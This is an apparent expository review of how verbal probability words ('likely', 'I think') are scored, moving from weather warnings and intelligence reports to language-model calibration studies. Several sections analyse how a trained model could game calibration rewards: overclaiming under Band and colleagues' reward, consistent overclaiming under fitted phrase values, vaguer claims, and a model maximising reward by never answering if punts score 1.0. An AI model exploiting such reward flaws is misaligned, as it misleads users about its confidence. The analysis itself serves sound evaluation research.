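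### Weights and lost detail

Someone has to decide how much errors at each boundary matter. Taggart and Wilke imagine a town where a river floods a causeway at 3 metres, closes a school at 4 and cuts off a third of the town at 6. After consulting residents, the warning service weights errors at these levels by 1, 3 and 10 respectively. Another town might choose different weights, and forecasting data could not be used to determine which were right.

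The weights given to the boundaries can change which forecasts score better. Taggart and colleagues compared an automated system with forecasts edited by meteorologists, using two years of daily rainfall at 110 places in New South Wales. The categories were divided at 50 and 100 millimetres of rain, and the rule was to warn of a level when the chance of exceeding it was above 25%. With four times as much weight on the higher boundary, the automated system scored 0.0072 and the edited forecasts 0.0074, a difference well within the range of chance. With equal weights, the published counts of hits and errors give 0.00437 for the automated system and 0.00434 for the edited forecasts, which reverses the order. Neither set of weights gives a forecaster a reason to misreport, but an evaluator who sees the results before choosing the weights could favour either set of forecasts.

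Another drawback is that differences within a band don't affect the score. On the ICD 203 scale, 81% and 94% are both "very likely" and receive the same penalty, so a forecaster has no reason to work out which is closer to the truth. Kahng and colleagues calculate how much detail is lost when beliefs are evenly spread and the bands are equally wide. If a reader takes each answer as the midpoint of its band, the average squared error is 1/(12k²) for k bands, or 0.0093 for three bands and 0.0017 for seven. Adding boundaries reduces this loss, but a scale with dozens of phrases would be harder to use than numbers.

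Words outside the scale, such as "could", still need a rule that doesn't reward vagueness. Counting "could" as "medium" would work in the lightning example, since a forecaster who believes the chance is 72% would get a penalty of 0.33 for "could" and an expected penalty of 0.28 for "high".

### When nobody has agreed a scale

This scoring depends on the forecaster knowing the boundaries. Taggart and Wilke argue, following earlier work on forecast evaluation, that an evaluator must announce either the scoring method or the rule for choosing a category before anyone makes a forecast. Otherwise two forecasters with the same beliefs can issue different warnings, and nobody can tell which of them made a mistake.

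A language model that answers an ordinary question with "likely" has usually been given no scale. Suppose it uses "likely" for anything above 50%, but an evaluator scores it at the ICD 203 boundaries. If the model assigns a 52% probability and answers "likely", its expected penalty is 0.03 higher than if it had answered "roughly even chance", even though "likely" was correct by its own definition. Putting the scale in the prompt solves this problem for new questions if the model follows the scale.

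For answers that already exist, an evaluator might try to infer the boundaries from the record. Taggart and colleagues studied this problem for warning services that had never stated how sure they needed to be before warning. Inferring the threshold from the ratio of misses to false alarms can give a badly wrong result. By that ratio, a service with three times as many misses as false alarms would be taken to consider a false alarm three times as bad as a miss, which implies a threshold of 75%. In their simulations, however, even a perfectly calibrated service that warns at 50% has more misses than false alarms when the event is uncommon. A method from signal detection theory, which models how people pick out a signal from noise, was generally more reliable, especially for rare events and less accurate forecasters. But it relies on assumptions about the shape of the data, and it estimates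 how a forecaster has used a word, which may differ from how the forecaster should have used it.

Even without an agreed scale, we can fairly expect events a model labels "very likely" to happen more often than events it labels "likely". We can also reasonably score "likely" against a single boundary at 50%, since in ordinary English the word means at least that much. But "almost certain" is on the same side of that boundary and would receive the same penalty, so a model could always use the stronger phrase without worsening its score.

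## Public intelligence reports: the probability a reader infers

When a forecaster has used no agreed scale, an evaluator can ask readers what probability the text conveyed and score their answers. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) tried this in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, with fourteen documents about Iran, Iraq, South Africa, Sudan and terrorism. Nine came from Stratfor, a company that sells geopolitical analysis, and three from the defence publisher Jane's. The other two were declassified judgments from US National Intelligence Estimates, which give the joint view of several intelligence agencies.

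### From a passage to a score

The researchers listed every event that a document predicted unconditionally, keeping close to the original wording even when it was vague. Experienced professionals then read the document and estimated the probability it implied for each event, leaving aside their own opinions, and the researchers averaged these estimates. Separate raters, who never saw the documents, looked into whether each event had happened. They could answer "I don't know", and one rater's verdict counted unless the other contradicted it.

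Four events from a 2007 estimate on Iraq show how this worked.

| Predicted event | Readers' probabilities | Average | Raters' verdicts | Distance from outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab groups in Kirkuk will violently resist Kurdish encroachment | 90%, 90%, 85% | 88% | yes, don't know | 0.12 |
| Outside actors will not be a major driver of violence | 80%, 85%, no answer | 83% | no, don't know | 0.83 |
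| Syria will provide a safe haven for exiled Iraqi Baathists | 90%, 95%, 70% | 85% | yes, yes | 0.15 |
| Turkey will eliminate a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq | 70%, 30%, 50% | 50% | yes, no | not scored |

The estimate described Turkey as "determined to eliminate" the haven. This phrase describes an intention but gives no odds, which may be why the readers inferred such different probabilities.

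Three people read all fourteen documents. The probabilities they inferred had an intraclass correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean identical answers, but one reader's averaged 71% and another's 62%. When two raters both gave a verdict on whether an event had happened, they agreed 79% of the time. If raters are equally reliable and make independent mistakes, each must be right about 88% of the time. Correcting for those mistakes changed little. Among events with an inferred probability of about 90%, the share that happened rose from 80% to 84%.

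Of the 237 events, 187 had a usable outcome. The inferred probabilities were well calibrated, with a miscalibration of 0.018, close to the Canadian analysts' 0.016. Discrimination was much weaker, with an average probability of 74% for events that happened and 52% for events that did not. The published figures imply a Brier score just under 0.20, compared with 0.237 for stating the base rate every time. Lehner and colleagues attribute the weak discrimination to the writers mostly choosing to discuss hard questions and events they thought likely. Six in ten of the inferred probabilities were between 70% and 90%.

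Readers usually inferred the probabilities years after the events, so they might have known the outcomes. For three Stratfor documents, they did so near the start of the forecast period, and calibration was about as good as for comparable older documents.

Lehner and colleagues mainly measured error as the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome. They chose this measure because it is easy to understand, and they acknowledge that it may not be a proper scoring rule. It rewards a writer for sounding certain, and switching to the Brier score would remove that incentive without any other change to the method.

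Asking readers for a probability also stops writers from avoiding a score by saying "could" or "might", as the Canadian analysts could. Most readers gave a number for 236 of the 237 events. But a fifth of the events still went unscored because nobody could determine what had happened, so a writer who wanted to protect a record would do better to be vague about the event than about its probability.

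### A disputed comparison with a prediction market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, used the method to compare US intelligence reports with a prediction market run inside the intelligence agencies. Participants traded with points, and the price served as the market's probability. The researchers drew 99 questions from 41 reports and posted them on the market. Five experienced analysts read the reports, with at most four of them assigned to any question. For each question, an analyst gave four probabilities in order: their own before reading, the one the report implied, the implied one adjusted for recent news, and their own updated one.

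The market's probabilities were on average 0.302 away from the outcome, and those inferred from the reports were 0.416 away, a difference of 0.114. The market had more recent information, but adjusting for recent news only brought the readers' figure down to 0.394. Neither did well in absolute terms. Only 18 of the 99 events happened, so someone who said 18% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.15. The market scored 0.188 and the inferred probabilities 0.252. (Nobody knew that base rate in advance.)

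Those two Brier scores come from *Too soon to tell*, a commentary by Mandel (2019), who had also led the Canadian research. Mandel doubted that the readers could set aside forecasts they had made minutes earlier. Their own probabilities and the ones they inferred had a correlation of 0.52. The five readers differed widely in accuracy, and those whose own forecasts were more accurate also inferred more accurate forecasts from the reports. Across the five, the average scores for the two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.98. The readers' own forecasts, made before they read the reports, scored 0.194, about the same as the market. On this view, the study compared the market with five analysts, and the reports had little effect on the result.

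In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied that two sets of forecasts about the same events will be correlated even if one doesn't bias the other. If someone guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies out a published forecast, the two lists will match closely because both show warm summers, even though the copying is unbiased. To separate this effect from bias, they also compared each reader's inferences with other readers' personal forecasts. The average correlation was 0.26 with other readers' forecasts and 0.43 with the reader's own. They estimated that readers' own beliefs explained about 12% of the variation in the inferred probabilities.

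That is a good answer to the figure of 0.52, but it still leaves some influence from the readers' own beliefs. That influence also seems to vary by person, since the correlation within a single reader ranged from 0.15 to 0.73. Lehner and Stastny also argued that a phrase like "fair chance" need not correspond to any correct number, and that they were measuring reports as readers understood them. This is reasonable for finding out how well reports inform people, but less helpful for grading the reports' authors, because a different panel would have given the same reports a different score. Having one group make personal forecasts and another infer probabilities would have avoided much of the dispute.

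### How far apart readers are

Leakage is only possible when a text can be read in more than one way. Two or more analysts read the reports for 83 of the market questions, and on 22 of those the probabilities they inferred were at least 50 percentage points apart.

People also disagree widely about what a single phrase means. Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022), in *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, combined results from 21 articles that asked people to put numbers on phrases. The averages rise in a sensible order, from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", but for 29 of the 35 phrases the studies differed by much more than chance would explain. In one study, people's numbers for "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%.

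Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. Without help, people's ranges overlapped the official ICD 203 ranges by 32% on average. Printing the numbers in brackets after the phrase raised this to 66%. A link to the official table raised it only to 39%, partly because fewer than half of the people given the link clicked on it.

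The spread in readings worsens the expected Brier score. If a phrase's average reading exactly matches the writer's belief, a reader who takes it to be d higher or lower adds d² to the expected score, so the average addition is the variance of the readings. In Wintle and colleagues' data, the standard deviation was 13 percentage points for "likely" and 20.7 for "unlikely", which adds 0.017 and 0.043 respectively. Averaging three independent readers' estimates before scoring cuts these additions to a third, so the resulting score overstates how useful a vague text is to a person reading it alone.

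### Training a language model on its reader's forecasts

Human readers are too slow and expensive to score the many thousands of texts a language model produces in training, so Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, used other language models as the readers. They define a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. This definition concerns the belief a reader forms from the text, which differs from a model's rating of how confident the text sounds.

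They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, in two stages. In the first, Llama wrote eight paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model, Claude 2, merged them into one. The merged paragraph expressed high confidence in an answer if most of the eight gave it, and low confidence if only one did. They then trained Llama to write paragraphs like these directly.

The second stage used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce more of the outputs that earn a high reward. Each round began with a trivia question that had a known answer. Llama received only a request for a paragraph on the topic. One simulated reader listed the answers the paragraph offered, and another gave each a probability based on the paragraph. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so higher is better here. Band and colleagues subtracted a penalty if the probabilities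 did not add up to 100%, and another if Llama's writing drifted too far from how it wrote after the first stage.

The table compares the result with a version of Llama trained only to include the correct answer. Each cell gives accuracy followed by calibration error, which is the average gap between readers' confidence in their top answer and how often it was right. Readers were simulated except where noted.

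| Test | Trained for correctness | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 63.3%, 0.367 | 61.0%, 0.166 | 64.7%, 0.108 |
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6%, 0.404 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 60.1%, 0.116 |
| Science exams | 56.1%, 0.439 | 54.9%, 0.313 | 56.9%, 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions | 38.0%, 0.620 | 38.5%, 0.389 | 38.9%, 0.342 |
| Claims in biographies | 39.9%, 0.601 | 44.5%, 0.301 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

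The model in the first column is a weak baseline. It rarely expressed doubt, and in the simulated tests Band and colleagues assigned it 100% confidence, so its calibration error on the questions equals its share of wrong answers. The improvement from the first stage alone to both stages is better evidence that rewarding the reader's forecast works, and it appears in every row.

The human result is also weaker than it looks. Band and colleagues picked 15 crowdworkers through two rounds of tests and later dropped five who often disagreed with Claude, so the rest were partly selected for interpreting statements as Claude did. Most of the model's confidence statements were percentages, which leave little to interpret, so the experiment provides less evidence about how people read "likely" or "I think" than its name suggests. For the biographies, Claude converted such phrases with help from a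 fixed word table.

Later work either removes the reader or trains it on human decisions. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), the model states an answer and a numerical confidence, and a proper scoring rule scores that number directly. The motive, as *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains, is that rewarding only correct answers encourages a model to guess when it is unsure. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the reader, using a simulator trained on about 21,000 human decisions to predict how people's decisions would split after they read a text and an explanation. People disagree so much that even a perfect simulator could predict only 72.9% of individual decisions.

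### What the reader's score rewards

Under Band and colleagues' reward, a model scores poorly if it says nothing, and also if it admits that the answer may be something it can't name. Suppose the model gives answer A a 30% chance and answer B a 20% chance, with the other 50% spread over many answers it can't name. The published formula treats any probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001 and subtracts five times the gap between the probabilities' total and 100%. The table shows the expected reward for three texts, omitting a constant common to all three. The last column uses the multi-answer Brier score, which sums the squared errors over all the answers.

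| What the text conveys | Expected reward (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | −14.2 | 1.00 |
| A 30%, B 20% (honest) | −7.8 | **0.87** |
| A 60%, B 40% | **−4.9** | 1.00 |

The reward favours overclaiming. Removing the penalty on the total would not fix this, because the honest text would still get −5.3. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the correct answer, so probability left unassigned adds nothing to the score. The Brier score also penalises probability placed on wrong answers, so the honest text scores better under it. Band and colleagues prove that their reward is strictly proper, but the proof assumes that the text can convey a probability for every possible answer.

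The trained model still expressed a wide range of confidence levels, which matched its accuracy fairly well on trivia. It evidently did not exploit the flaw fully, perhaps because of the penalty for drifting from the first stage. The biographies show signs of a milder evasion. Band and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy gain there to a higher proportion of less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

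Readers who already have an opinion pose another problem. Suppose a reader thinks a bill has a 40% chance of passing and moves halfway towards whatever the text says. If a model gives its probability of 72%, the reader ends up at 56%. The model would have to give 104% to bring the reader to 72%, so its best option is to write that the bill is certain to pass, which brings the reader to 70%. This makes the reader's belief more accurate but misleads anyone who takes the text literally. Band and colleagues avoided this problem by telling readers to ignore their background knowledge. Real users don't do that, and Mandel's evidence suggests that even professionals find it hard.

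### Scoring the improvement

If a text is scored by its reader's final probability, an empty text can also score better than a useful one because its reader knew more to begin with. Suppose the model believes 72%. A reader who already believes 68% and reads a paragraph with no information has an expected Brier score of 0.2032, calculated using the model's 72%. Another reader, whom a useful paragraph moves from 20% to 60%, has a worse expected score of 0.2160.

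The remedy is to subtract the reader's score with the text from the score the same reader would have had without it. If b is the forecast without the text, r the forecast with it and p the writer's belief, the expected improvement is

(b − p)² − (r − p)².

The uncertainty of the event, p(1 − p), cancels out. The empty paragraph now scores zero and the useful one 0.256. The writer cannot change b, so the subtraction does not affect which text scores best for a given reader and question. It makes comparisons between writers fairer and removes the advantage of addressing well-informed readers. It does not remove the incentive to exaggerate to readers who discount what they are told. A writer who can choose the questions could also score higher by picking ones on which readers are badly wrong, so the evaluator should choose the questions.

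The two measures can differ widely, as they did in Stastny and Lehner's data. Judged by the probabilities analysts inferred from them, the reports were less accurate than the analysts' own prior beliefs (0.252 against 0.194). Yet the analysts may have learned something from the reports. In 37 cases an analyst's forecast moved away from the probability they had inferred, and in 32 of those it became more accurate. One analyst started at 60%, judged that the report implied 75%, and ended at 25%. The reports' analysis of causes seems to have been more useful than their predictions, and a score for inferred probabilities would miss that.

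The size of the overall improvement is unclear. Mandel gives the readers' average score after reading as 0.150, which would be an improvement of 0.044. But the standard deviation published with it, 0.355, is almost exactly what a list of zeros and ones with that average would have. Brier scores look like that only if nearly every forecast is 0% or 100%, so the figure may be a mistake. In Stastny and Lehner's own count, forecasts became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that chance could explain. The readers had also thought about recent news before updating their forecasts, and there was no comparison group that did the same without reading a report, so it is unknown how much of any improvement came from the reports.

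That control is easy with simulated readers, because an evaluator can run the same reader with and without the text, and the second run will have no memory of the first. The 2026 work on explanations includes such a comparison, which tested its simulator on the source text alone to check that its predictions depended on the explanations. The simulated reader should know about as much as the intended audience, because even an excellent paragraph would earn almost no credit with a reader that already knows most trivia.

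## Hedged answers from language models

To score the hedge in "I think the film came out in 1994", an evaluator needs a probability for "I think". Researchers get one by looking the phrase up in a survey of what people take it to mean, by measuring how often the model is right when it uses the phrase, or by asking a second language model how sure the answer sounds. The choice of method can determine whether overconfidence is detected. Suppose people read "almost certain" as 95%, but a model is right in only 60% of the answers it gives with that phrase. An evaluator who uses the survey's 95% will detect the overconfidence, but using the model's own 60% would hide it. Studies that ask a second model mostly compare its rating with how consistently the first model gives the same answer, not with whether that answer is correct.

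### Survey tables and fitted values

In an early experiment, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to express its confidence in words with preset numerical meanings (*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, 2022). They split the range from 0% to 100% into five equal bands and gave each band a word, such as "lowest" or "medium". They measured how often GPT-3 was right on each type of arithmetic problem and trained it to add the word for the band containing that accuracy. For scoring, they converted each word to the midpoint of its band. Because the bands are equally wide, using midpoints doesn't shift the boundaries between them, as it does with the official intelligence phrases.

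The training labels were crude, so GPT-3 could learn to express low confidence in "10 × 10 = 100" because it got most two-digit multiplications wrong. It was underconfident on one test, where it typically solved 65% of the problems, compared with 21% of the training problems. Even so, a version that gave percentages had a Brier score of 0.220 on that test, better than the 0.341 of a constant forecast chosen on the training problems. On a test of multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant (0.155 against 0.153). The version that used words did about as well as the one that gave percentages. Lin and colleagues also tried replacing the five words with meaningless names, which worked slightly better.

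In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five chatbots, without further training, to answer factual questions and to pick a phrase from a list that ran from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They converted each phrase to a probability in two ways, using either a social media survey of 123 people or the model's accuracy when it used the phrase on a separate set of questions. The table shows the results for TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Lower calibration error is better. To compute selective accuracy, the evaluator ranks the answers from most to least confident and averages the accuracy over every possible cut-off. Higher selective accuracy is better.

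| Model | Calibration error, survey | Calibration error, fitted | Selective accuracy, survey | Selective accuracy, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.306 | 0.125 | 0.503 | 0.492 |
| GPT-4 | 0.241 | 0.082 | 0.651 | 0.632 |
| Claude 1 | 0.443 | 0.139 | 0.384 | 0.350 |
| Claude 2 | 0.381 | 0.099 | 0.530 | 0.446 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.376 | 0.047 | 0.407 | 0.435 |

Fitted values for the phrases cut calibration error by more than half for every model, although the models' behavior did not change. They did not make it easier to tell right answers from wrong ones. Across the study's three question sets, calibration error fell in 13 of 15 comparisons, but selective accuracy also fell in 13 of 15. New values can change the ranking of answers only if they reorder the phrases, and here the reordering seems mostly to have made the ranking slightly worse.

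### Calibrated by construction

Fitted values look so good because they match the accuracy observed for each phrase. Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It says "almost certain" for 100 of them and gets 60 right, and it says "possible" for the other 100 and gets 30 right. A survey table gives 95% for "almost certain" and 40% for "possible", while the fitted values are 60% and 30%.

| Conversion | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
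|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey table | 0.0663 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.2913 |
| Fitted values | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.2250 |

With the survey table, the model scores worse than someone who gives every answer a probability of 45%, the overall accuracy, which would score 0.2475. With fitted values it does better, and its calibration is necessarily perfect because the evaluator has defined "almost certain" as the share of those answers that turned out to be right. On new questions of the same kind, the calibration error would be small but not zero, as in Tian and colleagues' results.

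A second model might give the same answers but say "more likely than not" where the first says "almost certain", and "unlikely" where the first says "possible". Its fitted score would also be 0.2250, although its readers would be much better informed. If developers trained a model on this score and refitted the values as they went, the model could improve its score by sorting its answers into groups of different reliability, but not by using the words in their ordinary sense. The score would not penalize overclaiming as long as the model overclaimed consistently. GPT-3's success with meaningless names supports this, since a score of this kind can be good even when the words mean nothing to a reader.

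Fitted values are still useful for software that translates a model's phrases before anyone sees them. They also help diagnose how a model's use of a phrase differs from people's. In the example, an evaluator should report the gap between the fitted 60% and the survey's 95%. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, make this kind of comparison. They collected human values for 115 phrases from psychology and decision research, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then fitted a second set of values to models' answers in mathematics, science and medicine by minimising the logarithmic score. Phrases such as "faint chance" occur too rarely to fit on their own, so the method pulls their values towards those of phrases with similar meanings.

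Such a comparison is ambiguous in the same way as the Canadian analysts' underconfidence, because the gap may come from the model's confidence or from how it uses the word. The fitted value also depends on the questions. On an easy test, even a model's doubtful answers will mostly be right, so the value for "possible" will rise even if the model means the same thing by it.

### Comparing tone with consistency

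In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) ask whether the confidence expressed in a model's answer matches the model's actual confidence. They estimate the actual confidence from how often the model gives the same answer.

1. The model answers a question. A second model, the judge, picks out the claim and estimates how likely it is to be true from the wording alone. This is the claim's decisiveness. In the judge's instructions, an answer that begins "I think" has a decisiveness of 0.8.
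2. The model answers the same question 20 more times, and the judge counts how many of these answers contradict the claim. If four do, the model's confidence in the claim is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8.
3. The faithfulness of the answer is 1 minus the distance between the two numbers, averaged over the claims if there are several.

Faithfulness runs from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and does not depend on whether the answer is correct. Here are three possible answers to a question about the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, with the Brier score each would get if the evaluator treated decisiveness as a probability.

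| Answer | Repeats that do not contradict it | Decisiveness | Faithfulness | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sydney." | 20 of 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| "I think it's Canberra." | 16 of 20 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| "Canberra." | 12 of 20 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.00 |

The model that always says Sydney gets a perfect faithfulness score and the worst possible Brier score. Yona and colleagues defend this result. They argue that a model trained on conspiracy forums may assign full confidence to a falsehood, and that hedging would then misrepresent its confidence. They add that a model that cannot distinguish its true answers from its false ones could be calibrated only by hedging everything equally, which would make the hedges useless. These are good reasons to measure faithfulness separately, but a faithful model can still mislead someone who wants to know whether its answer is true.

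The measure rewards a model with fixed beliefs for reporting them. Plain distance from a yes-or-no outcome favours false certainty, as the first section showed, but here the target is a fraction such as 0.6, so the best decisiveness is also 0.6. However, training can also change the target. A model that answers "Canberra" without hedging and contradicts itself in 8 of 20 repeats could raise its faithfulness by hedging, but it could also learn to give the same answer every time, whether or not that answer is right. It could also make a vaguer claim, which fewer repeats would contradict.

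Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and weight each bin equally, so that they can compare models that differ in consistency. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness in each bin equals its confidence there and averages about 0.5 across the bins. The researchers tested five models from Google and OpenAI on two sets of factual questions. Without special instructions, the models did not hedge, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When told to hedge if unsure, most improved little, and the best reached 0.70. The models often hedged answers they gave consistently and failed to hedge inconsistent ones.

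Two later groups tried to do better. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and wrote prompts that told a model to reflect on its own certainty. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, retrained three small open models on answers with hedges added. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions, measured how often the answers agreed, and used that rate to choose each answer's hedge from a table based on Vogel and colleagues' review of human studies. For example, an answer that agreed with 55% to 70% of the samples got "likely".

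| Study | No instruction to hedge | Told to hedge | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues | 0.52–0.57 | 0.51–0.70 | none |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.36–0.54 | 0.50–0.62 | up to 0.75 on one set of questions |
| Eikema and colleagues | 0.52–0.53 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.71–0.79 |

Liu and colleagues' figures in the first two columns are averages over ten sets of questions. Their "told to hedge" figures use the best of several prompts for each set. The studies used different judges, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. Retraining had the clearest effect and left the answers almost unchanged. The largest model's accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop a model from being confidently wrong.

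Data from Liu and colleagues suggest that faithfulness can even rise as accuracy falls. For each model, they correlated its faithfulness score with the Brier score of its sampled confidence, where lower Brier scores are better. The correlation was positive for all 16 models, ranging from 0.04 to 0.66. If anything, the models tended to look more faithful on questions where their confidence was less accurate, though many of these correlations are too weak to mean much.

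### What happens to an answer that punts

All three studies instruct the judge to give a decisiveness of 1.0 to an answer that declines to answer the question, such as "I don't know which episode you're referring to". Whether this rewards evasion depends on how the score is then used.

Yona and colleagues drop punts before calculating any score, so the 1.0 never affects the result. Punts made up 1% of answers under the plain prompt and 10% under the prompt that asked for hedges. Liu and colleagues also drop punts, which never exceeded 5% of the answers. Eikema and colleagues do not say what they did with punts. If they kept them, each punt would count as perfectly faithful, because the judge is also instructed to treat a refusal as contradicting nothing, which gives it a confidence of 1.0. Punts would all fall in the highest of the ten bins, so they could raise only that bin's average. If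 the other answers in that bin averaged 0.8 and punts made up half of the bin, its average would be 0.9 and the final score would be 0.01 higher than without punts.

Refusals also affect the score through the 20 repeats. Suppose that 5 repeats agree with the claim, 5 contradict it and 10 are refusals. Under Yona and colleagues' rule, the model's confidence is 0.75, although the repeats that gave an answer were evenly split. A flat assertion then has a faithfulness of 0.75 instead of 0.5. Binning offsets most of this increase, because the answer moves up to a bin where flat assertions score about 0.75 anyway. A model that never hedges still averages about 0.5.

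The published scores therefore do not meaningfully reward a model for punting. Because the scoring drops punts, a model could gain slightly by declining the questions on which its tone fits its consistency worst, but nothing in the results suggests that the models did this. However, if a developer copied the judge's instructions into a training reward, kept the punts and took a simple average over answers, every punt would score a perfect 1.0, and a model would maximize its reward by never answering.

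### The judge's dictionary

Decisiveness scores depend on how accurately the judge reads hedges. Yona and colleagues inserted standard phrases into 100 answers and found that their judge's average for each phrase broadly agreed with a survey of people. Liu and colleagues ran a stricter check with 300 rewritten answers, correlating the judge's number for each answer with people's average number for the phrase. The correlation was 0.21 for Yona and colleagues' set-up and 0.67 for their own. The finding that models do not hedge unless asked still holds, because even a crude judge can tell that a sentence contains no hedge, but the scores of models that did hedge are less reliable.

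Even the better judge has some misleading examples in its instructions. One is a sentence saying there is little chance that anyone other than a certain Peruvian novelist directed a film. The sentence means that the novelist almost certainly did direct it, but the example gives it a decisiveness of 0.129, which fits the phrase "little chance" taken by itself. A judge that follows such examples scores phrases as if it were looking them up in a survey table, ignoring their context.

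Eikema and colleagues' judge, GPT-5, did much better in their check, where its rank correlation with human labels was 0.92. But the labels, the training hedges and the examples in the judge's instructions are all based on the same human norms. When Eikema and colleagues trained a model on a different set of phrases, they changed the judge's examples to match, and the score was 0.80 instead of 0.78. They take this as evidence that the choice of phrases matters little. It also means that the scores partly reflect how well the model and its judge share a set of definitions for the phrases, which an ordinary reader does not have.

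The retrained models can give answers that readers would misunderstand. In the table used for training, a claim supported by at most 10% of the samples becomes "impossible", and one supported by 10% to 20% becomes "almost impossible". On a test with many obscure films and books, the largest retrained model used one of these two phrases in 54% of its answers. Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it sometimes replied that it was almost impossible that Roger Michell did. A reader would take that as a denial, but the judge scores it as an answer given with low confidence. Eikema and colleagues also trained a version to predict a number instead of a phrase, so readers don't have to interpret a hedge. It scored slightly higher, at 0.81.

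### How models read probability words

If model judges read hedges differently from people, training on their scores will push a model towards the wrong words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability they attached to each of 11 expressions, ten times per expression. The models ranged from Llama 3 8B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer systems have since overtaken them. They compared the models' answers with norms that the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

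The models' probabilities put the expressions in the same order as people's do and matched people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other expressions, the models gave higher probabilities than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. People also disagree most about "possible", with some putting it near zero and others near 50%.

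Petridis and colleagues also added up the probabilities given to pairs of opposites, such as "unlikely" and "likely", which would total 100% if the two words were exact mirror images. People's totals are well below 100% and the models' totals are less far below it. The difference gives a rough estimate of the upward shift.

| Pair | People's total | Models' total | Average upward shift per word |
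|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely, very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 points |
| Improbable, probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 points |
| Unlikely, likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 points |

The shift appeared to be about 2 points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but with only 19 models this could be chance. When Petridis and colleagues asked for an explanation along with the number, most models gave more consistent numbers, but these were no closer to people's. A few models gave confused answers. GPT-5.4 nano once reversed the scale while explaining its number for "impossible" and answered 90%.

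In another test, each model chose a word for a probability and later, in a separate query, converted the word back into a number. On average, GPT-5.5's number was 4.5 points from the original and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6.6 points away. Four of the smallest models were off by more than 26 points, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Small models are attractive as judges because they are cheap, but some of them cannot accurately convert their own hedges back into probabilities.

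In a decisiveness score, this upward shift would penalise a model for choosing words that people understand correctly. Suppose a model gives an answer in 37% of its samples and calls it "possible", which people take to mean 37%. A judge that assigns the word 51% would take 0.14 off the model's faithfulness. In training, the model would learn to pick a weaker word, and people would then underestimate its confidence. Petridis and colleagues tested the words without examples and outside any sentence, so the worked examples in a judge's instructions may correct some of the shift.

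Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models assign a higher probability to the same phrase when it appears in a statement they treat as true. The effect was much larger in models than in people. Mandel suspected the same leakage in human readers of intelligence reports, and it could be serious in a judge that can already answer most of the questions.

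Duan and colleagues also conclude that models attach less uncertainty to "possible" than people do. They studied how models use phrases in their answers, whereas Petridis and colleagues asked models what the phrases mean. The agreement is suggestive but not conclusive, because a model could interpret a word as people do and still use it too freely.

### What an unprompted hedge reveals

Most users never ask a model how sure it is, so they see only the hedges it adds unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied these hedges in five models with downloadable weights: Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and Google's Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 27B. They asked each model 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe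 was this chief?" Two of the researchers graded the answers and sorted them by wording into hedged ("I think", "might"), assertive ("definitely") and a middle group for everything else.

Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge, with the share ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% versus 40.2%). The unhedged answers include the middle group, which contains answers with "likely" or "generally" as well as plain statements. The people sorting the answers agreed only moderately at first, but reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and sorting the answers again.

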